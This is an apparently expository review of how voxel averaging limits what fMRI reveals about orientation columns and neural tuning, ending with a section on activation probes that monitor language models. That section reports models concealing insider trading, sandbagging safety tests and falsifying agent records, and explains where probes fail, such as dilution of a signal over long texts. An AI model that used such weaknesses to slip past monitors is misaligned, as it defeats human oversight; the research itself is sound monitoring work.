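The measure equals 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and is negative if the preferences tend to reverse. It averaged 0.33 for radial voxels, 0.18 for tangential, 0.21 for vertical and 0.09 for horizontal. All four averages were significantly above zero, but only ten of sixteen comparisons were significant when each quarter of the visual field was analysed separately.

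The objection that grey dividing lines in the stimuli caused the tangential preferences applies mainly to the gratings. Both spirals cross those lines at 45°, so a simple edge effect should be about equal for the two. The spiral result is weaker, however, because the 56% accuracy from the horizontal voxels is only just significant (p < 0.04).

The opposite preferences could be real even if the voxels do not sample columns directly. Alink and colleagues suggest that veins about as wide as a voxel may produce these preferences, and say that their results do not show that ordinary fMRI can measure patterns of columns within a voxel.

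### Moving the voxels

Another test for columns is to shift the voxels between training a classifier and testing it. The shift should harm a readout based on columns far more than one based on a broad map. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam moved the scanner's slices by half a voxel, or 1 mm, between odd- and even-numbered runs. Decoding across the shift was still reliable for both gratings and spirals in the two people tested, so they concluded that columns were not the source.

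But biased sampling predicts only a partial loss of accuracy. A 2 mm voxel that moves by 1 mm keeps half its original tissue. If the columns' preferences were independent of one another, the voxel's orientation preferences before and after the move would correlate at about 0.5. This would halve the separation between the two stimuli along the classifier's learned weights, and an accuracy of 90% would fall to about 74%. Blur from blood vessels would make the fall smaller. The absence of a clear drop is therefore evidence against columns as the main source, but a small contribution could have gone undetected in two people. A source that varies over several millimetres, such as a large vein or a broad irregularity in the columns, would hardly change with a 1 mm shift.

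Alink and colleagues got a different result when they shifted the images in software after the scan. They moved the test patterns 1, 2, 4 and 6 mm in six directions. A 1 mm shift significantly lowered accuracy for four of the six combinations of stimulus and voxel group, and a 6 mm shift brought accuracy close to chance for all of them. They took this as evidence for information at several scales, including fine ones.

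The software shift is harder to interpret than the scanner shift. To move an image by half a voxel, the researchers averaged pairs of neighbouring voxels, which also smoothed the pattern. The shift also pairs each classifier weight with tissue of a different sensitivity, so accuracy could fall even if the underlying preferences formed a smooth map. The result at 6 mm hardly helps to tell a fine source from a coarse one. The cortex is only 2 to 4 mm thick and heavily folded, so a shift of that size can move a voxel out of the grey matter or into a part of the cortex that represents a different location.

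### Natural scenes

Gratings and spirals have fixed borders and only a few orientations, which makes it hard to separate orientation tuning from the effects of edges. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022) used responses to photographs instead. The data came from a public collection of 7-tesla scans with 1.8 mm voxels, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 different scenes over 30 to 40 sessions.

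The researchers passed each photograph through a bank of filters tuned to different orientations and spatial frequencies. For each voxel, they weighted the filters' outputs by its population receptive field, measured in separate scans. They then fitted two models to predict the voxel's response from these weighted outputs. The first had 8 parameters and combined all orientations equally, so it could capture vignetting but not a preference for orientation. The second had 57 parameters and could weight each orientation separately.

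Overall, the larger model predicted responses to new photographs no better than the smaller one, although it should have if voxels were tuned to orientation. Both models explained about 3% of the variance on average, and the smaller model had a slightly higher median (2.12% compared with 2.04%). The larger model's extra parameters can fit noise in the training data, which makes its predictions worse for voxels with a weak signal. Its advantage grew with signal quality, and orientation tuning did improve predictions for the voxels with the best signal.

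The preferred orientations formed a smooth map across V1. It was closer to a radial map than to a map with a vertical preference everywhere, or to one in which each voxel preferred vertical or horizontal depending on which axis of the visual field was nearer. It matched the radial map best 2° to 4° from the centre of gaze, and along the vertical and horizontal axes. The match was poor beyond 5°, but the photographs extended only 4.2° to each side, so many of those voxels had receptive fields centred outside the image.

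To check that vignetting was not responsible for the map, Roth and colleagues removed everything the smaller model could explain and fitted the larger one to the remainder. The map hardly changed. When they fitted the larger model to the smaller model's predictions instead, the preferred orientations had no visible organisation. This is strong evidence for a coarse bias beyond vignetting, provided that the smaller model describes vignetting correctly. One uncertainty is how it treats contrast. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that how a model scales its filter outputs could affect the size and extent of vignetting, although they doubt this would change their main results.

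Roth and colleagues write in their abstract that the findings "settle a long-standing debate in human neuroscience". The findings largely settle whether any orientation tuning reaches the fMRI signal once edges are accounted for. In the discussion, they are more cautious about the scale of the information that classifiers use, and write that the study "does not directly bear on this debate". They did not train a classifier, and they think the signal probably combines fine and coarse sources.

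The smooth map is also compatible with the opposite preferences from 2017, because the same patch of V1 could contain both a clear map and many voxels that depart from it. In the 2017 patches, 56.1% of voxels preferred the radial grating and 43.9% the tangential one. If the preferences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 6.5 times the average radial bias. If the voxels' deviations are also independent, averaging 400 voxels would reduce the scatter to about a third of the bias.

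Some of that spread is measurement noise, but we cannot tell how much from the percentages. To help find out, researchers could split each person's photograph sessions into two halves, subtract the smooth map from both, and check whether the remaining preferences agree. If they do, the voxels carry reliable orientation information that the map does not explain. If they do not, either the departures from the map are noise or the voxels moved too far between sessions for a columnar bias to repeat.

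### Imaging the columns directly

In 2008 Yacoub, Harel and Uğurbil reported imaging orientation columns in human V1 at 7 tesla. Other researchers have since taken the width of a human column from that work. *Cortical layer-specific differences in stimulus selectivity revealed with high-field fMRI* reports a largely columnar arrangement of preferred orientations in cats, measured through changes in blood volume. Differences in selectivity between layers were almost identical when the researchers used a camera to record signals from individual blood vessels. The blood supply can therefore preserve much of the fine structure, at least in cats and at higher resolution than ordinary human fMRI.

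The newest human test of orientation columns was less successful. Olman could not find repeatable preferences in single voxels of 0.6 mm. Olman also measured how strongly each voxel favoured some of the eight orientations over others, and on average this selectivity was no greater than expected by chance. It varied with cortical depth, but only because signal quality varied. The scans were gradient-echo, so a method less affected by large veins could still succeed.

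Researchers have had more consistent success with ocular dominance columns, which are wider. Haenelt and colleagues mapped them in all five of their volunteers with 0.8 mm voxels. Maps from two sessions correlated at 0.59 to 0.76 with gradient-echo scans, 0.19 to 0.49 with spin-echo scans, and 0.05 to 0.19 with blood-volume scans. A classifier could therefore have used the columns, at least in the parts of V1 where the pattern was stable.

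Even so, the classifier may have used a signal other than the ocular dominance columns. Haenelt and colleagues could also identify the stimulated eye from V2 and V3, areas not known to have such columns. Accuracy was lower there and declined with distance from V1. Most of V3 lay too far from V1 for their voxels to overlap, although blurring by blood vessels might have carried some signal across. The classifier could also have relied on a difference in colour or brightness, because one eye saw red dots and the other saw green. Imaging a fine pattern and decoding a stimulus from the same scans does not by itself show that the decoding depends on the pattern.

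### Reading orientation from magnetic fields

Veins cannot explain what is decoded from magnetoencephalography (MEG), because MEG records magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in neurons. MEG also has much finer time resolution than fMRI, but its spatial resolution in visual cortex is only several millimetres. *Can visual information encoded in cortical columns be decoded from magnetoencephalography data* (Cichy and Pantazis, 2015) used 306 sensors to record responses to gratings and spirals shown for a tenth of a second.

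A classifier could tell whether a grating was tilted 45° to the left or right of vertical, starting about 50 milliseconds after the grating appeared. Its accuracy peaked at around 100 milliseconds. In another experiment, it could distinguish orientations only 30° apart. Information this early probably comes from the first wave of activity in V1 rather than from signals returning from other areas, although the method cannot locate the source with certainty. Cutting the gratings into tiles and swapping the tiles lowered accuracy, but only from about 95 milliseconds onward. The overall form of a grating therefore seems to affect the signal later than its orientation does.

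To test the edge explanation, Cichy and Pantazis trained a classifier on circular gratings and tested it on elliptical ones. According to Carlson's original model, a circular grating produces a slightly elongated pattern of activity, and the classifier relies on the direction of the elongation. If so, stretching the grating the other way by more than about 2% should make the classifier choose the wrong orientation almost every time. The classifier remained accurate even at a 20% stretch.

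This result counts against Carlson's version of the edge effect but not against the later account of vignetting. An ellipse still has edges that cut across the ends of the stripes and edges that run alongside them. The extra response would appear in nearly the same places as with a circle, so a classifier that used it should still work.

Spirals are a better control for edges because both spirals meet the ring's border at the same angle. Cichy and Pantazis could decode spirals too, but as with fMRI, a preference for vertical stripes could explain this. Their tilted gratings rule out that explanation because both are equally far from vertical, but a radial preference could then be responsible. They ruled out each bias with a different pair of stimuli, but no single pair excluded both, so the results do not establish that the information came from columns.

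They also used a simulation to test whether columns could in principle produce a readable signal. They placed model columns about 0.88 mm apart on a reconstruction of one person's V1, gave each a random level of activity, and calculated the field at the sensors. With realistic noise, a classifier distinguished pairs of these patterns with 96.1% accuracy. The cortex's folding helps, because currents in neighbouring pieces point in different directions and produce different fields.

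However, the simulation favours columns by assuming completely random activity. Such activity differs by chance between large areas as well as between neighbouring columns, and MEG may detect mainly the differences between large areas. More regular columns would leave less for a classifier to use, as in Kamitani and Tong's simulation of voxels. The MEG result therefore shows that columns could supply a signal if they are irregular enough, but not how much of the real signal comes from them.

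### A source with several parts

The tests make more sense together if a voxel's preference p has several parts:

p = M + L + E + noise

A readout can draw on a smooth map, local departures from that map, and the effects of edges, in proportions that depend on the stimulus, the voxels and the type of scan. The natural-scene study gives good evidence that the smooth map exists. When Roth and colleagues swapped the frames around gratings in 2018, most of the readout followed the edge effects. The opposite preferences among neighbouring voxels suggest that local departures are large enough in some places to outweigh the smooth map, though this evidence is weaker and edges may account for some of it.

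None of the human experiments with voxels of 2 or 3 mm shows that L comes directly from columns within each voxel. Uneven sampling of columns, veins that drain some columns more than others, and irregularities several millimetres wide would all produce local departures from the smooth map. Researchers could help separate these sources by shifting the scanner's slices by 1 mm, if they first subtracted the smooth map, which would otherwise hide a change in L. Preferences from unevenly sampled columns should weaken substantially after the shift, while those from wider irregularities should remain. Comparing gradient-echo with spin-echo scans of the same people could then show how much of what remains depends on larger veins, provided that the two types of scan had similar noise.

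## What averaging destroys and what it keeps

Whatever the source of the orientation signal, each voxel reduces the activity of several hundred thousand neurons to one number. Linear algebra shows which differences between activity patterns this averaging removes and which it only weakens.

### Differences that cancel

Let x be the activity of n neurons and y the m values that an instrument records from them:

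y = Ax

Each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one measurement. If m is smaller than n, some changes to x leave y unchanged. These changes form the null space of A, which has at least n − m dimensions. For example, 400 voxels with 400,000 neurons each reduce 160 million numbers to 400, so the null space has all but 400 of the original 160 million dimensions.

Suppose four neurons respond to one stimulus with the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) and to another with (0, 1, 0, 1), and two voxels each average a neighbouring pair. Both stimuli then produce the voxel pattern (0.5, 0.5), because the difference between the neural patterns, (1, −1, 1, −1), lies in the null space of the averaging.

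No later analysis of y can restore the difference. The general rule is the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Mutual information, as Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) define it in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, is the amount by which our uncertainty about one variable falls when we learn the other. If a stimulus θ affects y only through x, and g is any analysis of y, then:

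I(θ; g(y)) ≤ I(θ; y) ≤ I(θ; x)

With two equally likely stimuli, the four neurons carry one bit of information and the two averages carry none. Although processing cannot add information, it may still help a classifier with little training data by discarding noise. Averaging many neurons into each voxel cannot be undone, unlike smoothing the voxels afterwards.

Complete cancellation requires an exact balance. If each voxel instead gives its first neuron a weight of 0.6 and its second a weight of 0.4, the two stimuli produce (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). A classifier can tell these patterns apart, but the distance between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.28. If the scanner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each voxel, the best classifier is right 76% of the time. If the four neurons were recorded separately, with the same noise on each, the best classifier would almost never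 be wrong.

Even without noise, the two voxel values do not reveal the pattern that produced them. The output (0.6, 0.6) fits every pattern of the form:

(1 + 2s, −3s, 1 + 2t, −3t)

If activity cannot be negative, s and t can each take any value from −0.5 to 0. The first neuron in a pair might have an activity of 1 and its neighbour 0, or the first might have an activity of 0 and its neighbour 1.5. An analyst who already knows that only two patterns are possible can identify the right one, but the measurement does not provide that knowledge.

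### Random mixtures and local averages

Some measurements with far fewer outputs than inputs preserve the distances between patterns quite well. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, measuring P points in an N-dimensional space along M randomly oriented axes roughly preserves all the distances between them, provided that M is large enough. As Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen explain, the required M grows only with the logarithm of P and does not depend on N. In one standard version of the lemma, about 1,040 measurements are enough to keep every squared distance among 92 patterns within 20% of its true value, and about 2,110 are enough for 9,200 patterns.

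Random weights can preserve a fine-grained difference that a local sum cancels. Let d be the difference between two patterns across four neurons, and give each neuron a weight of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. If d is (1, −1, 1, −1), the square of the weighted sum is 0, 4 or 16, depending on the coins. Over many measurements with new tosses, it averages 4, which is the squared length of d. The average is also 4 if d is (1, 1, 1, 1), so random signs treat fine-grained and uniform differences alike on average. A local sum, with every weight equal to +1, gives a squared value of 0 for the fine-grained difference and 16 for the uniform one.

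Voxels probably fall between these cases, because their weights are positive but unequal. Suppose the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected squared output for a difference d is then:

(½ Σdᵢ)² + (1/12) Σdᵢ²

The first term depends only on the sum of the differences. The second comes from uneven weights, and it is the only part of a balanced, fine-grained difference that survives. The uniform difference produces 13 times the squared output of the alternating one with four neurons, and 49 times with 16. A voxel can therefore keep some trace of fine structure, as biased sampling requires, but coarse differences dominate the distances between voxel patterns.

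The arrangement of the neurons matters as much as the weights. If neurons with different preferences were scattered at random, each voxel would average a random sample of them, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen would expect voxels and neurons to give similar distances. They suggest this may be why cell recordings and fMRI sometimes agree surprisingly well about which images a brain region treats as similar. Neurons in V1 are arranged in too orderly a way for this to hold, so its voxels preserve information about position much better than information about orientation.

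### Recovering the pattern itself

Recovering x is harder than preserving distances. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, can recover x from fewer measurements than unknowns if x is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are nonzero. It searches for the sparsest pattern that fits y, or in practice for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

Suppose two measurements cover the same four neurons, which contribute to them in the ratios 1:0, 0:1, 1:1 and 1:2. If only one neuron is active, the ratio of the measurements identifies it. For example, a reading of (2, 2) must come from the third neuron with an activity of 2. If two neurons can be active, the ratio is no longer enough, because the first and second together can also produce (2, 2). Too much noise also prevents identification, because a reading of (2, 3) lies between the ratios for the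 third and fourth neurons.

The four neurons must also contribute to the outputs in different ratios. With the 0.6 and 0.4 weights from the earlier example, an output of (0.6, 0) could come from the first neuron alone, with an activity of 1, or from the second alone, with an activity of 1.5. Both patterns have a single active neuron, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them. Random measurements usually avoid this ambiguity, but local averages create it because neighbouring neurons contribute to the same outputs in nearly the same proportions.

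Voxels also meet the other conditions poorly. The number of random measurements required is roughly a constant times k log(N/k), where k of the N units are active. If 100 voxels cover seven columns each, and a grating strongly drives the columns whose preferred orientation is within 20° of its own, about 156 of the 700 columns are active. The formula then gives 234 measurements before multiplying by the constant, but there are only 100. The shortage is far worse if the units are individual neurons, and fMRI noise is rarely low.

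A pattern with many active neurons can still be sparse if it combines a few known components, because the analyst then only has to find those components. Strong expectations about the input help in a similar way, and they are one reason people can recover text from an embedding, a vector that summarises a passage.

### Spikes pooled from several neurons

An electrode in the cortex often picks up spikes from several neurons at once. Researchers usually separate the spikes by neuron using the shape of their electrical waveforms, a slow and partly subjective process called spike sorting. In *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019) examined what happens if researchers skip this step and count every spike above a voltage threshold.

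They first simulated 200 electrodes, with six neurons on each in their main example. What matters is the correlation ρ between the tuning curves of neurons on the same electrode. If each of n curves varies with variance s², their sum has variance:

n s² (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For six neurons, the variance of the summed activity is 30s² when ρ is 0.8 and 6s² when ρ is 0. It reaches zero when ρ is −0.2, the lowest correlation that every pair among six neurons can share. In the simulations, pooling preserved the shape of the population's activity well at correlations of 0.8 and 0 but badly distorted it at −0.2. Trautmann and colleagues found no such anticorrelation among neighbouring neurons in their recordings from monkey motor cortex.

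They then used unsorted spikes to repeat the analyses of three published studies of monkeys reaching for targets. In one, population activity rotates in a plane during a reach. The best plane captured 23% of the variance with sorted neurons and 21% to 23% with unsorted spikes, depending on the threshold. A second study, which compared reaches with and without time to prepare, also gave the same result.

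The third study was a harder test. It had found that activity during preparation stays mostly in combinations of neurons that cancel out before they reach the muscles, so the brain appears to use a null space of its own. Preparatory activity had been 5.6 times as strong in these combinations as in those that drive movement. With unsorted spikes, the ratio was 3.8 at the most permissive threshold, which was barely significant, and about 2 at two stricter thresholds, which was not significant. The effect was in the same direction, but its size depended on the processing more than one might expect from the overall claim that the conclusions survived.

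Trautmann and colleagues also used the theory of random projections to predict how the distortion depends on the experiment. Let ε be the largest fractional error in the distance between any two points of the population's activity. For M electrodes, C experimental conditions, trials of duration T and activity that changes appreciably over a time τ, ε² should vary in a straight line with:

(1/M) ln(CT/τ)

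Doubling the number of electrodes halves this quantity. Increasing the number of conditions from 8 to 108 raises it by only about 60% if each trial lasts ten times τ. The recordings followed the predicted line, although its slope differed between datasets.

The result depends on how simple the activity is. In these reaching tasks, 10 to 15 dimensions capture about 90% of the variation in activity averaged over trials, and the researchers recorded from 96 or 192 electrodes. Trautmann and colleagues caution that studying sensory areas may require many more measurements, and that pooled spikes cannot be used to determine what individual neurons respond to.

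Voxels in V1 are a much less favourable case, both because they pool far more neurons and because the tuning curves they pool can cancel. If a voxel covers seven columns with evenly spaced preferred orientations, the columns' tuning curves add up to a nearly constant total. The average correlation between pairs of curves is close to −1/6, the value at which the variation in seven curves cancels completely.

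### Faces that neurons distinguish and voxels do not

Researchers can check what voxels miss by recording from single neurons in the same brain region they scan. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, compared neurons with voxel patterns in the macaque's face patches, several small brain regions that respond strongly to faces. Voxels from every patch revealed the angle from which a face was seen but not whose face it was, even though neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain represented identity very strongly.

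Dubois (2013) describes an earlier version of the experiment in detail in a doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*. Two monkeys saw four faces from five angles in a 3-tesla scanner. The scans used 1 mm voxels and an injected contrast agent that made the signal about three times as clear. A classifier trained on 159 neurons from AM, the patch nearest the front, identified the faces almost perfectly, but the same kind of classifier could not identify them from AM's voxels.

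The voxel readout of viewing angle, in contrast, matched the neuronal readout even in its mistakes. In a patch called AL, both neurons and voxels tended to confuse the left profile with the right. Dubois also correlated the distances between images in the neuronal data with those in the voxel data. Shuffling the identity labels hardly changed the correlation, but shuffling the viewing angles reduced it to chance.

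A weak signal could not easily explain the failure, because the signal in one monkey's AM was about as clear as in two patches of the other monkey where the classifier could read the viewing angle. AL is even more informative, since its neurons carried both identity and viewing angle but its voxels revealed only viewing angle. The code for viewing angle in AL was slightly sparser than the code for identity, so the failure was not due to identity depending on fewer active neurons. The clear difference was in how the neurons were arranged. Those within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer similar viewing angles but showed no detectable similarity in their preferences for identity.

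This makes clustering the most plausible explanation, though the comparison has weaknesses. Most of the neurons came from different monkeys than the scans did, and experimenters had pooled them over many sessions, but 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys also carried information about both identity and viewing angle. One of the four faces was brighter than the others, which probably explains why it was easy to identify from the other patches in one monkey's scans.

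Dubois also tried to get around the averaging by changing the neurons' responses before the scanner combined them. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to one face and half to another, so that both faces produce the same total. If the first face appears repeatedly, the neurons that respond to it adapt and the total falls. Switching to the second face should raise the total again, so blocks with several identities should produce a stronger signal than blocks with one. In the two monkeys, varying the identity had no consistent effect, but neither did varying the viewing angle, which the voxel patterns had already revealed. The lack of a consistent identity effect is therefore weak evidence that the neurons don't encode identity. Dubois also considered the experiment too small.

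### How much a failed readout tells us

The more likely a readout was to detect information if it was there, the more strongly a failure suggests that the information is absent. Suppose we think it equally likely that a region does or does not represent identity, and that a classifier gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the classifier would detect a real representation 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of one from 50% to about 10%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 42%.

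Successfully decoding one property does not settle which of these cases applies to another. In the macaque experiment, viewing angle was a good positive control for the scanner and the classifier but a poor one for identity, because the two properties are arranged differently in the cortex. A better control would be a property that neurons are known to represent and that is arranged similarly to identity. Without one, researchers can simulate the measurement and estimate how often a readout would succeed if the neurons did carry the information.

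### Similarities that change order

Averaging can mislead researchers even when a readout works. Many studies compare brain regions or models using representational dissimilarity matrices, which list the distance between a region's or model's responses to each pair of stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen describe a worst case in which averaging reverses the order of these distances.

Imagine a disc with a horizontal or vertical bar in its left half, its right half or both. Four groups of V1 neurons respond to left horizontal, left vertical, right horizontal and right vertical bars. Two horizontal bars produce (1, 0, 1, 0), two vertical bars (0, 1, 0, 1), and a single horizontal bar on the left (1, 0, 0, 0). Now let one voxel cover the left half of the disc and another the right half, each with weights of 0.6 for horizontal and 0.4 for vertical:

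| Compared with two horizontal bars | Squared distance in neurons | Squared distance in voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Two vertical bars | 4 | 0.08 |
| One horizontal bar on the left | 1 | 0.36 |

The two vertical bars are the more different stimulus when measured by neuron responses, but the single horizontal bar is more different when measured by voxel responses. A researcher who took the voxel distances at face value would conclude that V1 is sensitive to the bars' position but hardly to their orientation.

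The effect also occurs with photographs. In their AlexNet simulation, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen used 92 photographs and 500 simulated voxels for each of 12 simulated participants. Changing how widely the voxels averaged often altered the distances more than switching to a different layer did. When they compared the voxel data directly with the original layers, the best match was the wrong layer in two of five cases. A Bayesian version of the comparison was wrong in three of the five, each time assigning a probability of almost 1 to the same incorrect layer.

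Their remedy is a measurement model, which predicts what the instrument would record if a given theory of the neurons were true. The analyst simulates the averaging for each candidate layer and compares the resulting distances with the data. Since nobody knows exactly how widely a real voxel averages, they tried 20 widths, θ₁ to θ₂₀, and averaged the probability of the data d under layer m over all of them:

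p(d | m) = (1/20) Σ p(d | m, θᵢ)

With this model, they identified the correct layer in 58 of 60 individual datasets, and in all five cases when they combined participants. They did not need to know which units each voxel sampled. A new set of 500 voxels gave almost the same distances, as expected from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma.

The simulation favoured the method, because the analysis assumed the same kind of averaging that produced the data, and the true layer was always among the candidates. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen had not yet tried the method on real fMRI data. The errors in the analysis without a measurement model show more generally that a near-certain answer can be wrong when every candidate leaves out the averaging.

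### The width of a reconstructed tuning curve

Inverted encoding models, another popular method, use voxel responses to produce a curve that looks like a neuron's tuning curve. The analyst models each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the responses of several hypothetical channels, each tuned to a different orientation. The analyst estimates the weights from training data, then inverts the model to calculate the channels' responses from new voxel patterns. These responses, plotted against the channels' preferred orientations, peak near the orientation of the stimulus.

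In 2018, Liu, Cable and Gardner tested whether the width of this curve reveals how sharply neurons are tuned. They used high- and low-contrast gratings because single-neuron recordings indicate that lower contrast weakens the response without widening the tuning. The reconstructed curve was still broader at low contrast. In simulations, they reproduced the broadening almost exactly by weakening the neurons' responses relative to the noise, without changing the tuning width. Broader neural tuning could also widen the curve, so we cannot tell from the curve alone whether the tuning width or the signal-to-noise ratio has changed.

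A rough calculation shows why a reconstructed tuning curve broadens when neurons respond more weakly but noise stays the same. A tuning curve is a sum of waves, and the faster ones give it a sharp peak. When noise affects the estimated weights, each wave keeps about S/(S + N) of its height, where S is its signal power in the voxels and N is the noise power. If N is 1, and S is 4 for a slow wave and 1 for a faster one, the reconstruction keeps 80% of the slow wave and 50% of the faster one. If the neurons' responses fall by half, both values of S fall to a quarter, and the fractions become 50% and 20%. The faster wave has lost proportionally more, so the reconstructed curve is broader.

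In *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) accepted this result but replied that the method was never meant to measure individual neurons. They consider inferring neural tuning from voxels ill-posed, because many different sets of neurons could produce the same measurements. In their view, the curve describes how well the population represents the stimulus, and a decline in that quality is worth knowing about whatever its cause.

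They also pointed out that Liu and colleagues had estimated separate weights for each contrast, so the broadening could have come from the training data, the test data or both. They recommended estimating one set of weights from a balanced or neutral dataset and using it for every condition. Any difference between the curves must then come from the test data, though it could still be noise.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, objected that the curve is not a unique description of the population either. Let R hold the channels' responses and W their weights, so that the model predicts voxel responses of RW. For any invertible matrix P:

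(RP)(P⁻¹W) = RW

The new channels, RP, fit the voxels exactly as well as the old ones, so an analyst cannot use goodness of fit to choose between them. Gardner and Liu simulated 100 voxels of neurons with single-peaked tuning, then analysed them using channels with two peaks. The reconstructed curve also had two peaks when there was little noise, but appeared to have one when there was more. An analyst could easily have mistaken this difference for a change in how the population represents orientation.

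Sprague and colleagues advise using the same channels and weights throughout, which makes conditions easier to compare, but the shape of the curve still depends on which channels the analyst chose. Gardner and Liu therefore propose calculating how probable each orientation is, given the voxel responses. In their simulations, this produced a single peak at the correct orientation even with two-peaked or random channels. The width of the new curve represents the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains after the measurement, but it still combines the effects of neural tuning and noise.

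Better scanners would not entirely remove the ambiguity. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that different sets of tuned neurons can produce exactly the same distances between stimuli. Suppose two neurons respond to three stimuli with (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), so that each neuron responds most to one stimulus and equally to the other two. Rotating these three points by 45° around (1, 1) gives (1.7, 1.7), (0.3, 1.7) and (1, 1). The first neuron now responds differently to all three stimuli, and the second responds equally to the first two. The distances haven't changed, so even a perfect record of them would not reveal how either neuron is tuned.

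## Monitors that read pooled activations

A probe reuses activations that a language model already computes, so it adds very little computation. This is the main argument for using probes as monitors. The usual alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, can double the computation if the second model is as capable as the first. The drawback of a probe is that it has to pool the activations of a whole text, and the pooling method determines which texts it will miss.

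### What a cheap monitor can detect

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or could be identified from particular words. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Their average AUROC was above 0.91 on six test datasets that differed from the training examples, including real conversations and medical records. The probes performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

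By one estimate, a monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a probe with attention pooling needs 16,384, roughly a millionth as many. The probe's figure assumes that the activations are already available. Running the 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain them would take more computation than running the smaller monitor.

A monitor with a good AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of low-stakes ones. If 1,000 in a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

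McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. In their two-stage system, the probe scores every conversation, and a language model examines only those with the least certain scores. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters examined 40% of the conversations, the combined system did as well as that model did alone on all of them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes for deception, also using Llama-3.3-70B, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes the method and repeats part of it on a smaller model. Each pair of training examples contains the same true statement, cut off before its end, but one example follows an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be deceptive. Since the words of the statement are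 identical, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction. The probe learns to tell the two apart, then scores every token of a new response and averages the scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. They also tested them on 371 role-playing scenarios that gave a character a reason to lie, where the AUROC was 0.964. On the same scenarios, Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached only 0.706 with Llama-3.1-8B. They consider the smaller model the most plausible reason for the gap, although their probe also read a different layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that spurious cues in the training data can also make such probes fail.

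*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use tools under pressure. A second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processes the record of what the agent did and supplies the activations, so the probes do not need access to the agent itself. On records from Gemini agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

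If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to detection rates of about 79% and 71%. The observed fall is much steeper, which suggests that a few harmless turns score as high as most of the falsifications. The false-alarm rate is also per turn, so at a 2% rate, an agent that takes 20 harmless turns would set off at least one false alarm about a third of the time if the turns were independent.

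### Turning token scores into one score

Let xᵢ be the activation at token i, and let sᵢ = w·xᵢ + b be its score from a linear probe. A text of N tokens then has N scores, and the common pooling methods combine them as follows:

| Method | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N |
| Last token | s_N |
| Maximum | the largest sᵢ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of sᵢ over T consecutive tokens |
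| Attention | Σ aᵢ(v·xᵢ) + b, where aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ) |

Attention pooling uses two learned vectors. The first, q, sets the weight of each token, and the second, v, sets how strongly each token counts for or against the property. McKenzie and colleagues describe a probe that wrongly classified a request mentioning a jammer as low-stakes because it gave most of the weight to the words "research" and "purposes", even though "jammer" counted strongly towards high stakes.

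With a linear probe, the order of averaging and scoring makes no difference, because multiplying by w distributes over the sum:

w·((x₁ + … + x_N) / N) + b = ((w·x₁ + b) + … + (w·x_N + b)) / N

Someone who stores only the average activation of each text can still compute the mean score of any linear probe on that text, including a probe trained later.

The equality fails if a nonlinear step comes before the averaging. Neural networks often use a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a text has two tokens, whose inputs to such a unit are +3 and −3. Averaging the inputs first gives 0, so the unit outputs 0. Applying the unit first gives outputs of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. A second text with inputs of 0 and 0 gives 0 in either order, so the results differ between the two texts only if the unit is applied before averaging. A probe with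 a nonlinear step may therefore need the activations of individual tokens rather than a stored average.

### How a long text dilutes a signal

Suppose the scores of ordinary tokens are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a single incriminating token scores 10. That token raises the mean score of the text by 10/N. The standard error of the mean, its typical random variation, is 1/√N. The token's effect, measured in standard errors, is therefore:

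(10/N) / (1/√N) = 10/√N

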